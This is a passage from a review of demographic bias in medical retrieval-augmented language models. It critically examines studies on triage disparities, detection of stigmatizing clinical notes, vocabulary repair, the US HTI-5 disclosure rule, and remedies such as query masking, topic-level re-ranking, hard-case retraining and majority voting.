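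| People with little recorded care | Missed drugs and diagnoses | Strong for one system | Yes, for that system |
| Speakers of languages other than English | Less relevant documents | Mostly indirect | No |
| People in several of these groups | Varies with the combination | Little | No |

The evidence on **race and ethnicity** is extensive but inconsistent. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, the few differences that remained significant within a single model favoured Black patients. They also cite FairMedQA, a test of twelve models in which accuracy differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups.

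Triage results vary just as much. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, adding details such as race or language led MedGemma 27B to rate 31% of cases as less urgent and 9% as more urgent. Qwen2.5-7B kept its rating in 81% of cases, and in 95% after further training on the task. These figures combine several details, so they don't show which patient groups lost priority.

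The ICML study of retrieval shift comes closest to showing that a source is to blame, but measuring how much of the extra sensitivity came from the search would require a run with fixed documents. Researchers would also have to show that one group received worse answers, which the NeurIPS study did not find.

There is good evidence that **women** have been undertreated in the past. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A system that retrieved those patients' records could repeat the pattern.

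In *EQUITRIAGE*, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Asking one of the models the same question again changed only 0.4%, so random variation probably doesn't explain that model's result. But the repeat test used a different hosting service. Yang, Levy and colleagues' results also show why researchers should compare such swaps with harmless rewording.

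Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, train a model to imitate the triage decisions in past health records, then use it to measure gender disparities in those decisions. A hospital that used such a model for triage would reproduce the disparities even if the model had no tool for searching records, because it would have learned them in training.

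Research on **transgender and nonbinary people** mostly concerns the sources. It has found demeaning names in vocabularies and frequent stigmatizing language in notes, but the link from these to worse recommendations is an inference. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) tests the models directly. The attributes Suenghataiphorn and colleagues list from their 38 studies include disability, language and smoking, but not gender identity.

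The clearest evidence that a source can cause harm concerns **people with stigmatized conditions**. When Huang and colleagues changed the wording of the note, all nine models recommended less intensive care. A model can also react to the condition itself. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit, checked against patient outcomes, that found harmful changes in priority when the case mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use. Race, language and insurance did not have this effect.

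A much larger test also points to stigma. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. The models sometimes changed triage priority, tests and treatment because of a patient's background, and recommended too many mental health assessments for some profiles. Again, the models had no retrieved documents. The researchers repeated 100 cases and found no significant differences between runs, but Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that overall rates can stay steady while many individual answers change.

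For **people with little recorded care**, the way a system uses records can cause harm, as PACE-RAG's failure on patients with no medication history shows. No one has shown that this harms one demographic group more than another, and the records may make that hard to check. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* says that race fields are often missing or outdated, and not at random. An audit that drops patients whose race is unknown could therefore leave out many of the people with the least recorded care.

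### Patients who don't use English

Most medical RAG systems search with embeddings, and most of the embedding models were trained mainly on English text, according to Yang, Wong and colleagues. They warn that such systems may misread questions, patient records and local guidelines in other languages, and so retrieve the wrong documents. Only six of the 251 studies they reviewed focused on places with few resources. The review shows that developers have neglected these patients, but it doesn't measure how much worse the systems' answers are for them. Tang and colleagues' results suggest the gap could be real, since retrievers also had trouble with African American Language, which is much closer to standard English than Spanish or Hindi is.

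Adding "speaks Spanish" to an English case tests only whether the model treats the patient differently because of the label. The triage audit that found no harm from language therefore doesn't show that a question written in Spanish would get an equally good answer.

Researchers could adapt the attribution test for this by asking the same question in Spanish without documents, with documents found by the Spanish query, and with documents found by an English translation of that query. If the answers improved a lot with the last set, the search would be at fault. If they were still worse than the answers to the English question with the same documents, the model would be at fault.

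### Combinations of groups

A study of more than five million US emergency visits found that Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a triage priority, according to *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026). Because this comparison changes race and sex together, it can't show whether the combination matters or whether two separate effects add up. To find out, researchers need all four groups:

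interaction = (Black women − White women) − (Black men − White men)

Suppose a model recommends an opioid for 60% of White men, 55% of Black men, 55% of White women and 40% of Black women. The interaction between race and sex is (40 − 55) − (55 − 60) = −10, so the model recommends an opioid for Black women 10 percentage points less often than the separate effects of race and sex would predict. Measuring this interaction as precisely as the average racial gap takes about four times as many cases, which is one reason the evidence is limited.

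Lee and colleagues, whom Young and Matthews cite, found gaps between combinations of race and sex in emergency triage by language models. Fairfax and Wilder (2026), in *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care*, used videos of patients to study how clinicians' notes vary with race and gender. Such an experiment can show whether clinicians introduce bias when they write the notes, before any model reads them.

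### Test questions built from a knowledge graph

The number of combinations grows quickly, so writing test cases by hand takes a lot of time. Adiba and Beheshti (2025), in *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, use a knowledge graph to generate them:

1. Software extracts facts from existing medical questions as triples, such as (patient, lives in, Johannesburg).
2. A language model turns the triples into a description of a patient.
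3. A second model writes four versions with different combinations of age, gender and location.
4. The model under test lists the facts as triples, adds related facts from its own knowledge, and then suggests causes of the symptoms.
5. Another model scores the answers for bias, from 0 to 1.

Here the graph helps expose bias rather than supply medical facts for the answer. The model adds the related facts itself in the fourth step, so the test mainly measures the model's own bias.

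On one dataset, with GPT-4o as both the tested model and the judge, the combined score for age, gender and location was 0.22 for the original questions, 0.41 for the altered questions, and 0.69 when the model also had to reason through triples. Adiba and Beheshti conclude that their method reveals hidden bias.

But the method may also create some of the effect it measures, because the prompt tells the model to connect the patient's details with risk factors. Location is often medically relevant. In the paper's example, a 66-year-old man has a fever and a rash after a safari, and a doctor should consider tick bite fever and malaria. A high score for location could therefore reflect sound medical reasoning.

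The scoring also needs better checks. The comparison used only 20 random questions and answers, and one published score is 1.24, above the top of the scale. Fifteen postgraduate students compared the method's answers with those produced without the triple-based reasoning. In all five scenarios, most judged the method's answers more biased, but the result was statistically significant in only three.

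An earlier method, from *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Bias Patterns in Medical LLMs* (2024), uses a graph of PubMed articles to find papers that cover both a health condition and a form of bias. A language model then writes test cases from the full papers. This ties the cases to published evidence, but it works best for biases that researchers have already described, so groups neglected in the literature would get few test cases.

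## Correcting notes and vocabularies before a model reads them

A hospital can try to correct a note or vocabulary that is a source of bias before a clinical language model processes it. To correct notes, software first has to find the stigmatizing language, and researchers disagree about which words to look for.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons*, compared four published lists of stigmatizing terms, each with between 53 and 185 entries. Of the 321 different terms, 276 (86%) appeared on only one list. Only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" appeared on all four. The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. One advises people on how to talk about diabetes, and another is for searching hospital admission notes.

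The team also scored how close each word on one list was in meaning to each word on another. The average was 1.52, and a score above 2.5 suggests a strong connection. This average probably exaggerates how much the lists disagree, because even two identical lists would score low if they contained words as different as "junkie" and "unwilling".

### The same word in two sentences

A word list that includes "refused" flags both "She refused the MRI because she is claustrophobic" in one note and "She refused the MRI again despite repeated explanations" in another.

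A classifier learns from sentences that people have labeled. It estimates the probability that a new sentence is stigmatizing and flags the sentence if that probability is above a threshold, often 0.5. For example, it might assign 0.3 to the claustrophobia sentence and 0.9 to the one with an exasperated tone, so it would flag only the second.

A language model can detect stigmatizing language from instructions alone. The best prompt in tests by Chen and colleagues lists five signs of such language: doubt about the patient's credibility, disapproval of the patient's decisions, stereotyping, details that make the patient seem difficult, and emphasis on the doctor's authority. It then gives the sentence, points out the possibly stigmatizing word, and asks whether it conveys stigma. For the claustrophobia sentence, the model should answer no, because the note gives a reason for the refusal.

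The meaning of "denies" also depends on context. "Denies chest pain" is the usual way to record that a patient has none, but "denies drinking, though his breath smells of alcohol" suggests that he is lying. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, give the example of a "junky" cough, which has nothing to do with drugs.

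The context can also lie outside the text the detector reads. Chen's team supplied about 15 words on either side of each sentence, so the detector would miss an explanation on the previous page. Methods that start from a word list also skip sentences that contain no listed word. Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025), in *From Context to Care*, describe a note in which a patient mentions using tobacco in cultural ceremonies and the doctor warns her about smoking. They argue that the warning could stigmatize her beliefs. A doctor might reply that it is ordinary medical advice, and a word list cannot resolve that disagreement.

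### How accurate the methods are

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the 5,043 MIMIC-IV sentences that human readers had labeled. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are stigmatizing, and recall is the share of stigmatizing sentences that the method flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Every sentence in the set contained a suspicious word, so a word list would flag them all. The top row of the table shows the score for flagging every sentence.

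| Method | Labeled examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2, plain question | 0 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2, five signs in the prompt | 0 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3, five signs and examples | 32 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa, trained classifier | 3,543 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

When the prompt asked only whether a sentence conveyed stigma, Gemma-2 had a lower F1 than flagging every sentence would have. Describing the signs of stigma helped a great deal, and 32 examples brought Llama-3 close to a classifier trained on more than 100 times as many. The team tested only small models because the rules for using MIMIC-IV kept them from sending sentences to cloud-based ones. Larger models might do better.

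Model settings also affect the detection of stigmatizing language. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes, about half of them stigmatizing. They varied the temperature and gave the models either six labeled examples or none.

| Model and prompt | Temperature | Stigmatizing notes flagged | Other notes correctly left alone | Accuracy |
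|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with examples | 0.25 | 94.1% | 47.4% | 70.2% |
| 8B, no examples | 0.25 | 15.2% | 98.3% | 57.6% |
| 3B, with examples | 0.75 | 38.2% | 91.0% | 65.1% |
| 3B, no examples | 0.25 | 2.0% | 99.7% | 51.9% |

Examples raised accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points, while changing the temperature shifted it by less than 3. But much of the examples' effect was to make the models flag notes more readily. Without examples, the larger model missed most stigmatizing notes, but with them it flagged more than half of the harmless ones, including some with neutral phrases such as "controlled diabetes". The prompt did not define stigmatizing language, which may partly explain why these results are worse than Chen's.

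Xavier and colleagues also found higher accuracy on emergency department notes (69.4%) than on plan-of-care notes (55.8%). In both types, the models flagged 35% to 39% of stigmatizing notes and did not flag about 85% of the others, so accuracy was higher on emergency notes mainly because fewer of them were stigmatizing.

Sethi and colleagues studied language about addiction in 77,104 intensive care notes from MIMIC-III. They measured how well each method detected stigmatizing notes using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for stigmatizing notes and for all other notes. A Llama-3 model with further training scored 0.970, the same model with language guidelines in its prompt scored 0.890, and a keyword search scored 0.680. On a harder set, where every note contained a listed term and an expert had judged the context, the scores fell to 0.896, 0.690 and 0.340.

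Half of the notes in the main test were stigmatizing, far more than a hospital would normally see. The further-trained model scored 0.978 on a similarly balanced sample from the University of Wisconsin, but 0.759 on all 288,130 Wisconsin notes, only 0.72% of which had a stigmatizing label. With so many ordinary notes, the F1 for those notes stays close to 1, so the F1 for stigmatizing notes must have been only about 0.52. Both samples contained the same 2,072 stigmatizing notes, and the model missed few of them, so it must have flagged about 2,000 notes correctly and 3,700 falsely in the full set.

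An addiction specialist reviewed 93 apparent false alarms from the MIMIC-III test and decided that in 10 of them the model was right and the label was wrong. When Sethi and colleagues prompted the model to explain the 93 flags, it withdrew 45. They see this as useful flexibility, but they did not prompt it to explain its correct flags, and it might have withdrawn many of those too.

### Errors that differ between patient groups

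A detector can also work less well for the patients who most need it. Xue and colleagues tested several detectors on 151 of their MIMIC-IV notes. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for their best model.

| | Gender-expansive patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatizing notes missed | 10 of 45 | 3 of 20 |
| Harmless notes wrongly flagged | 7 of 27 | 6 of 59 |

A standard BERT classifier did much worse, wrongly flagging 14 of the 27 harmless notes about gender-expansive patients and 5 of the 59 about other patients. Stigmatizing language was far more common in the gender-expansive patients' notes, so the classifier may have learned to treat words like "transgender" as signs of stigmatizing language.

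Misgendering accounts for much of the difficulty, because the detector has to compare each pronoun with an identity stated elsewhere in the note. When the team excluded misgendering from the definition, the best model's gap in false alarms shrank from 15.8 percentage points to 3.7.

Xue's team also tried giving each group its own threshold. With misgendering included, this cut the gap in false alarms to 6.7 points and nearly closed the gap in missed notes, with no loss of accuracy. But the sample is so small that the improvement in false alarms amounts to two fewer for gender-expansive patients and one more for everyone else. A hospital would also need to know which patients are gender-expansive, which the gender field in the record often doesn't show.

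In Chen's tests, recall for trained classifiers differed by up to 10.8 points between age groups and 6.4 between racial groups, while the gaps for prompted language models stayed below 1.6. These results favour prompting, but the team did not test for gaps by gender identity, and each test set had only about 14 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients.

### Flag, rewrite or withhold

Suppose a detector finds "Noncompliant with warfarin, refuses blood tests" in a patient's file. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the dose depends on regular blood tests. The sentence blames the patient, but it also contains a fact the next doctor needs.

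The hospital could flag the sentence for a clinician to review, as Xue and colleagues recommend. This keeps the fact, but it works only if someone acts on the flag. If most flags are false, as the Wisconsin scores imply, clinicians may start to ignore them. Chen and colleagues worry about the opposite, that too many flags could make clinicians hesitant and their notes vague. Flagging is also of limited use for old notes, because the clinicians who wrote them may have left.

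Software could instead rewrite the sentence as "Has not taken warfarin as prescribed and has declined blood tests". Zhou, Hu and colleagues suggest also recording how many days the patient took the drug, but software can do that only if the number is in the record. Otherwise it may drop the fact or invent one. Haldar and colleagues add that no single neutral wording is correct, because patients and communities disagree about which terms are respectful.

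Withholding the sentence is the riskiest choice. Without it, a model given a drug list that includes warfarin and a test result showing too little effect might recommend a higher dose. If the patient then began taking every tablet, she could bleed dangerously. False alarms also do more harm with this approach, because each one removes harmless text. A hospital that withheld every note flagged by the BERT classifier would lose about half of the harmless notes about gender-expansive patients and 8% of those about others, creating a new gap between the groups. Withholding is easier to defend for an insult that carries no medical information.

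When software drafts the notes, preventing stigmatizing language may be simpler than correcting it later. Sethi and colleagues cite a study in which 14 language models answered 60 clinical questions, and adding guidelines on addiction language to the prompt reduced stigmatizing language by almost 30%.

The four detection studies measured agreement with human labels, and none tested whether correcting a note improves a model's later recommendation. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who had the model making the decision rewrite the note itself. This helped less than longer reasoning. A better test would run the same notes through a separate detector, correct what it flagged, and measure whether the gap in treatment scores shrank. It should also include the neutral notes, to check that false alarms don't make the recommendations for them worse.

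### Repairing the vocabulary

Some flagged phrases are official diagnosis names. "Alcohol abuse" was one of the most common terms in Sethi's notes and is also the name of code F10.1 in ICD-10-CM. Removing it from the text of a note would leave it in the patient's list of diagnoses.

The simplest repair is to rename a concept and keep its code, so that existing records need no change. Entity linking software still has to recognize the old name, because old notes contain it, but developers can put only the new name in the prompt. Renaming is not enough if the concept is in the wrong place in the vocabulary. "Gender identity disorder" would lead a graph search to other mental disorders under any name, so it needs to be replaced with a different concept, such as "Transgender identity".

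Adding a concept mainly helps future patients. ICD-11's separate code for premenstrual dysphoric disorder, for example, doesn't show which patients recorded under ICD-10 had it. A new concept may also start with few links in a knowledge graph, and reweighting can't add the missing ones.

Corrections also take time to reach a model. For a system like DR.KNOWS, SNOMED International has to publish the change, the National Library of Medicine has to include it in the UMLS, and then the developer has to rebuild the graph. If the change took six months to reach the UMLS and the developer rebuilt the graph once a year, the old term could remain in use for up to 18 months. Developers can shorten the wait by keeping their own table of replacement names, but they must also check that mappings between vocabularies don't reintroduce the old term.

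### What US developers must disclose

A hospital that buys a decision support tool can't check for such problems unless it knows what the tool was built from. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 kinds of information about it, including the data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performs. A new federal rule called HTI-5 will remove this requirement, along with a duty to manage the tool's risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic's trade article *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also reports that the rule eliminates these disclosures, known as "model cards". The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and three of its amendments follow on January 1, 2027,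 according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services*.

The federal office behind the rule argues that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that choose and monitor software. This objection is strong because many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

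Even the old requirement may have revealed little about inherited bias, because it covered the data a tool learned from, and a developer can replace a knowledge graph or document collection without retraining the model. Hospitals can use their contracts to ask for the vocabulary version, the date of the graph, the contents of the search collection, and notice when any of these changes.

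## Changing the query, the search and the answer

If a hospital can't correct the notes or documents, developers can change how the system uses them. They can take patient details out of the search, filter the results, retrain the model, or ask it about several versions of the same patient and combine the answers. Each remedy acts at one point in the system, so it can miss bias that enters elsewhere.

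### Taking patient details out of the search

The simplest remedy for retrieval shift is to leave the patient's race out of the search query but keep it in the prompt that the model answers. The search would then return the same documents for two versions of a patient that differ only in a race label. In the invented four-run test, the share of answers that change would fall from 15% to about 7%.

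Deleting the race or ethnicity label from a query still leaves clues in language, culture or geography, as *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) explains. For example, a note that mentions a Spanish interpreter could make the search favor articles about Hispanic patients. The software would also need to identify which details, such as pregnancy, should stay in the query.

A language model can also rephrase the query. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, simple rewriting reduced retriever biases by 54% overall but failed when several biases acted together. Part of the gain came from making the retriever's scores more variable, which is less useful than breaking the link between the scores and misleading features of the text. The biases tested include a preference for literal word matches, so the 54% doesn't measure how much rewriting would reduce retrieval shift.

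Some guidance recommends telling the model to consider equity, but this can lead it to add details that were never in the case. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added a one-sentence instruction of this kind to medical questions that gave no demographic details. All 47 models tested sometimes invented details such as a race, an age or poor access to care. Most of these additions were harmless, but some changed the recommended answer. If the same model also wrote the search query, an invented race could affect the search.

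### Restating what the patient said

Removing labels does not change the way a patient talks. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient with money and work worries, and a patient who describes symptoms through family, tradition and metaphor. The clinical version of one case includes "no hallucinations", while in another version the patient denies seeing "phantoms or spirits". Given the patient's wording, most models chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations, apparently because they treated the denial as a symptom.

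The team tried several remedies on small and medium-sized open models. The table shows average accuracy for the 11 models that could carry out all of them.

| Method | Clinician's wording | Patients' wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Ignore how the patient talks | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
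| Fill in a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

Rewriting halved the gap, mainly by improving the answers to patients. The instruction to ignore how the patient talks narrowed the gap only by worsening the answers to the clinician's wording. The fixed form narrowed the gap as much as rewriting did, but it lost medical facts and lowered accuracy for everyone.

Rewriting also worked better here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment with stigmatizing notes. One likely reason is that these patients' accounts still contained all the original facts, whereas some of the stigmatizing notes had lost the explanation for a missed appointment or treatment.

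But the rewrites contained invented facts. About a third gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically off by eight years, and between a fifth and a third included a made-up vital sign, test result or dose, so a doctor should still see the patient's own words. The experiment can't show that tone alone caused the gap, because the patients' versions were more than twice as long and the team generated them at a higher temperature setting. Part of the benefit came from giving the model the original exam question after the rewrite.

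### Filtering and reordering the documents

Filtering search results can improve medical answers in general, because many of the results are irrelevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged the passages and answers for 200 questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of questions had no relevant passage at all. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors by 6 percentage points from 68%.

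The team then trained a filter on the experts' judgments. They also tried query rewriting, in which the model drafts an answer that the system uses as a new query. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of questions when given 16 passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filter | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
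| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.6% |

Using both together beat ordinary retrieval on every dataset. Compared with no retrieval, GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three datasets, where it already did well. Stronger current models may gain even less.

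Kim and colleagues did not compare patient groups, so these gains don't show that either method reduces bias. The filter kept only about two-thirds of the relevant passages, and it could lose more for some groups than for others. Rewriting the query could also carry the model's bias into the search. If the draft attributes a woman's chest pain to anxiety, the new query will be about anxiety. The filter in *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* only partly reduced the effect of patient details.

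Other methods change the mix of documents. In *Fair RAG*, Haque, Fu and colleagues reorder the results towards a target share for each group, estimate the remaining skew and adjust the model's output to offset it. The target is hard to choose in medicine, since the best articles on chest pain may not concern any particular group. Changing the mix can also overcorrect. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, documents that contradicted a stereotype shifted the bias against the other group. Lunardi and colleagues drew patient records at random, which evened out exposure but reduced accuracy.

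### A separate correction for each topic

A system can favour men on some topics and women on others, so that the two biases cancel out in the average. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this with questions that name one man and one woman who are both correct answers. The model should reply "both". The gap for a topic is:

GD = P(chooses only the man) − P(chooses only the woman)

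Across five of the nine topics in one dataset, the gap averaged 0.0175 in absolute value. The signed average was −0.0004, which looks almost perfectly fair because positive and negative gaps largely cancelled out.

To reduce the gaps, they trained a separate re-ranker for each topic:

1. They measured which gender the system favoured on that topic.
2. They gave the language model one retrieved document at a time and sampled five replies, to see which person the document led it to choose.
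3. They formed pairs of documents in which one, c, led the model to choose the disfavoured gender more often than the other, r.
4. They trained the re-ranker to score c above r without moving far from its original scores.

For each pair, the training minimizes:

loss = −log σ(s_c − s_r) + (λ/2) × [(s_c − s_c⁰)² + (s_r − s_r⁰)²]

Here s is a document's new score, s⁰ is its original score, σ turns the difference into a probability, and λ sets how strongly training keeps the new scores close to the original ones.

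On new questions from the training dataset, RoMQA, the average size of the gap across the nine topics fell by 51%, from 0.0169 to 0.0083, with no loss of accuracy. On a second dataset, the gap fell by 40%. A single re-ranker for all topics didn't help, because it pushed most topics in the same direction.

Medicine was the only RoMQA topic whose score got worse, rising from 0.0046 to 0.0058. The documents rarely contained answers to the medical questions, so they yielded few training pairs. But both figures are around half a percentage point, and medicine improved on the second dataset. The questions were about people rather than care, such as who died of a stroke, so the method is untested on clinical advice. It also treats gender as binary.

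Separate corrections could still matter in a hospital. If a system recommended too little pain relief and too many mental health assessments for women, a general push towards more care would fix the first error and worsen the second.

### Extra training on difficult cases

Retraining can reduce the model's own bias, including its tendency to do worse on some groups' records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, trained models to write chest X-ray reports, summarize those reports and summarize medical papers. Training normally uses every case in a batch. Their algorithm uses only the hardest ones, which it finds by adding two scores:

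difficulty = word-prediction loss + ranking loss

The word-prediction loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the reference text. The ranking loss is high when the model ranks a poor draft above a better one, where a draft's quality depends partly on whether it names the right diseases.

The rule selects cases that are difficult for the model, without using race, sex or age. A group's cases get extra training only if they are harder for the model. Suppose group B makes up a quarter of a batch but half of its difficult cases. If the algorithm trains only on the difficult cases, half of the training cases will come from group B.

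The method reduced gaps between groups by more than 30% overall, and accuracy usually changed by less than 2%. Adding male cases to match the number of female ones had not removed the gap between the sexes, partly because reports also differ in length and in the number of diseases they mention.

The direction of the bias depended on the measure. Reports for Black patients tended to match the reference wording better than those for White patients, but named the diseases less accurately. A developer who checked only the wording would have concluded that the model served Black patients better.

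The algorithm still treats radiologists' reports as correct. If radiologists missed a disease more often in one group, extra training on that group's reports would teach the model to miss it too. Retraining also doesn't change the sources supplied to the model. A hospital that rents a model from a company may be unable to retrain it.

*EQPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that read medical images as well as text, giving more weight to underserved groups during reinforcement learning. For one model, it cut the largest gap in F1 between groups by 42.7%. If demographic labels are missing, EQPO groups similar cases automatically, which could help hospitals with incomplete records of patients' race.

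### A vote among versions of the same patient

A developer can ask about the same patient several times, changing the race and gender each time, and use the most common answer. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, by Ji, Zhang and Wang, tested this and other remedies in systems that searched medical abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia. The models were DeepSeek-R1 in two sizes, Llama-3-8B and PMC-LLaMA-13B. The questions came from three multiple-choice sets (MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU) and one open-ended set, EquityMedQA.

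The team compared five strategies:

- The plain system, with no remedy.
- Step-by-step reasoning that separates medical facts from demographic details.
- Counterfactual filtering, which changes the patient's demographic labels and checks for inconsistent or discriminatory answers.
- Adversarial prompting, which rewords the question to rely less on socially sensitive terms.
- A majority vote across versions of the patient, on top of the other filters. For open-ended questions, the system groups similar answers and picks the largest group.

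They used two measures of fairness. Ŷ = 1 means that the model's answer is correct, Y = 1 means that the question is answerable, and g and g′ are any two groups:

demographic parity gap = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g′)|

equal opportunity gap = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, g) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, g′)|

Demographic parity usually compares how often each group receives a given decision, such as a referral, whether or not the decision is correct. Here it means the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Equal opportunity is the same difference measured only on answerable questions. The table shows the results for the smaller DeepSeek model on MedMCQA.

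| Strategy | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.7% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Counterfactual filtering | 21.3% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial prompting | 21.0% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Majority vote | 22.9% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

On the open-ended questions, the vote cut the parity gap from 0.15 to 0.08. It also gave every model its best score on every question set.

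Without the vote, the filtered system already had a parity gap of 0.09 on MedMCQA, so the vote accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.06 reduction.

The team also measured document overlap, the number of documents that versions of a question share divided by the number of distinct documents they retrieve in total. In the plain systems it ranged from 61% to 76%. With 15 passages per search, two versions with 70% overlap would share about 12. But overlap was a poor guide to fairness, since in a comparison of two retrievers, the one with less overlap had smaller gaps. On MedQA, overlap also ranged from 67% to 74% across the plain systems, even though the search runs before the model answers and should return the same documents for every model.

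### Why the voting result is hard to trust

Forty-two of the 60 multiple-choice scores are below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options. Llama-3-8B scored 7.9% on MedMCQA in the plain system. Kim and colleagues tested the closely related Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval on the same three question sets and found accuracies of 53% to 74%.

Lack of medical knowledge can't easily explain scores so far below chance. The scoring software probably failed to recognize many answers. If a model were right 55% of the time but the software could read only a third of its answers, the model would score about 18%. A remedy could then raise the score by making answers easier for the software to read, and a gap between groups could partly reflect formatting.

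The remaining gap is also puzzling. If all versions of a patient share one vote, they all receive the same final answer and are all right or all wrong, so both gaps should be zero. The team may have held a separate vote for each group, for example by pooling the male, female and nonbinary versions of Hispanic patients. Or the groups may not all have included the same questions, since the number of versions varied between experiments.

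Every multiple-choice question should have a correct option, so the parity and opportunity gaps should be equal, but they differ. Ji and colleagues suggest that some groups had more answerable questions than others, but that shouldn't happen if every group had versions of the same questions. The mismatch is further evidence that some of the reported gap may come from differences in question difficulty.

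Even a perfect vote would fix only some kinds of bias. If a system retrieved the old kidney equation and the equation delayed a transplant only for the Black version of the patient, the versions for the other three races would outvote that one. But if a doctor wrote that the patient "claims" to be in pain, the word would appear in every version and influence every vote.

Voting can also remove a difference that should exist. Four races and three genders make 12 versions, four of them female. If the model rejected a drug only for the female versions because it could harm a pregnancy, the vote would still favor the drug, eight to four. The team acknowledges that voting may hide clinically relevant differences.

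Twelve versions also need 12 searches and 12 answers, which takes roughly 12 times as much computation. Developers could run them at the same time to limit the delay. Some of the benefit may come from asking repeatedly, since Bellibatlu and colleagues made answers more stable by taking the majority answer from five identical runs. A fair test would compare 12 versions of the patient with 12 repeats of the original.

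A substitute that takes less computation is to tell the model to repeat its reasoning within one answer. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases. They found ten significant differences by race or sex with a basic prompt, four with a prompt to repeat the diagnosis ten times, and none with a prompt to think step by step.

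One study suggests that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias. But it included 288 comparisons with no correction for the number of tests, so about 14 would be significant by chance, and 14 were. The study is therefore weak evidence both that the models were biased and that the prompt helped. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, longer reasoning reduced the effect of stigmatizing notes but did not remove it.

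### From test questions to patient care

Researchers tested these remedies on exam questions, published cases, archived scans and questions about famous people. None of the tests followed patients whose doctors used the system.

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of attempts to reduce bias in older healthcare algorithms and found that none had tested a remedy in real care either. The review covers studies published up to November 2022, so it offers little evidence about language models.

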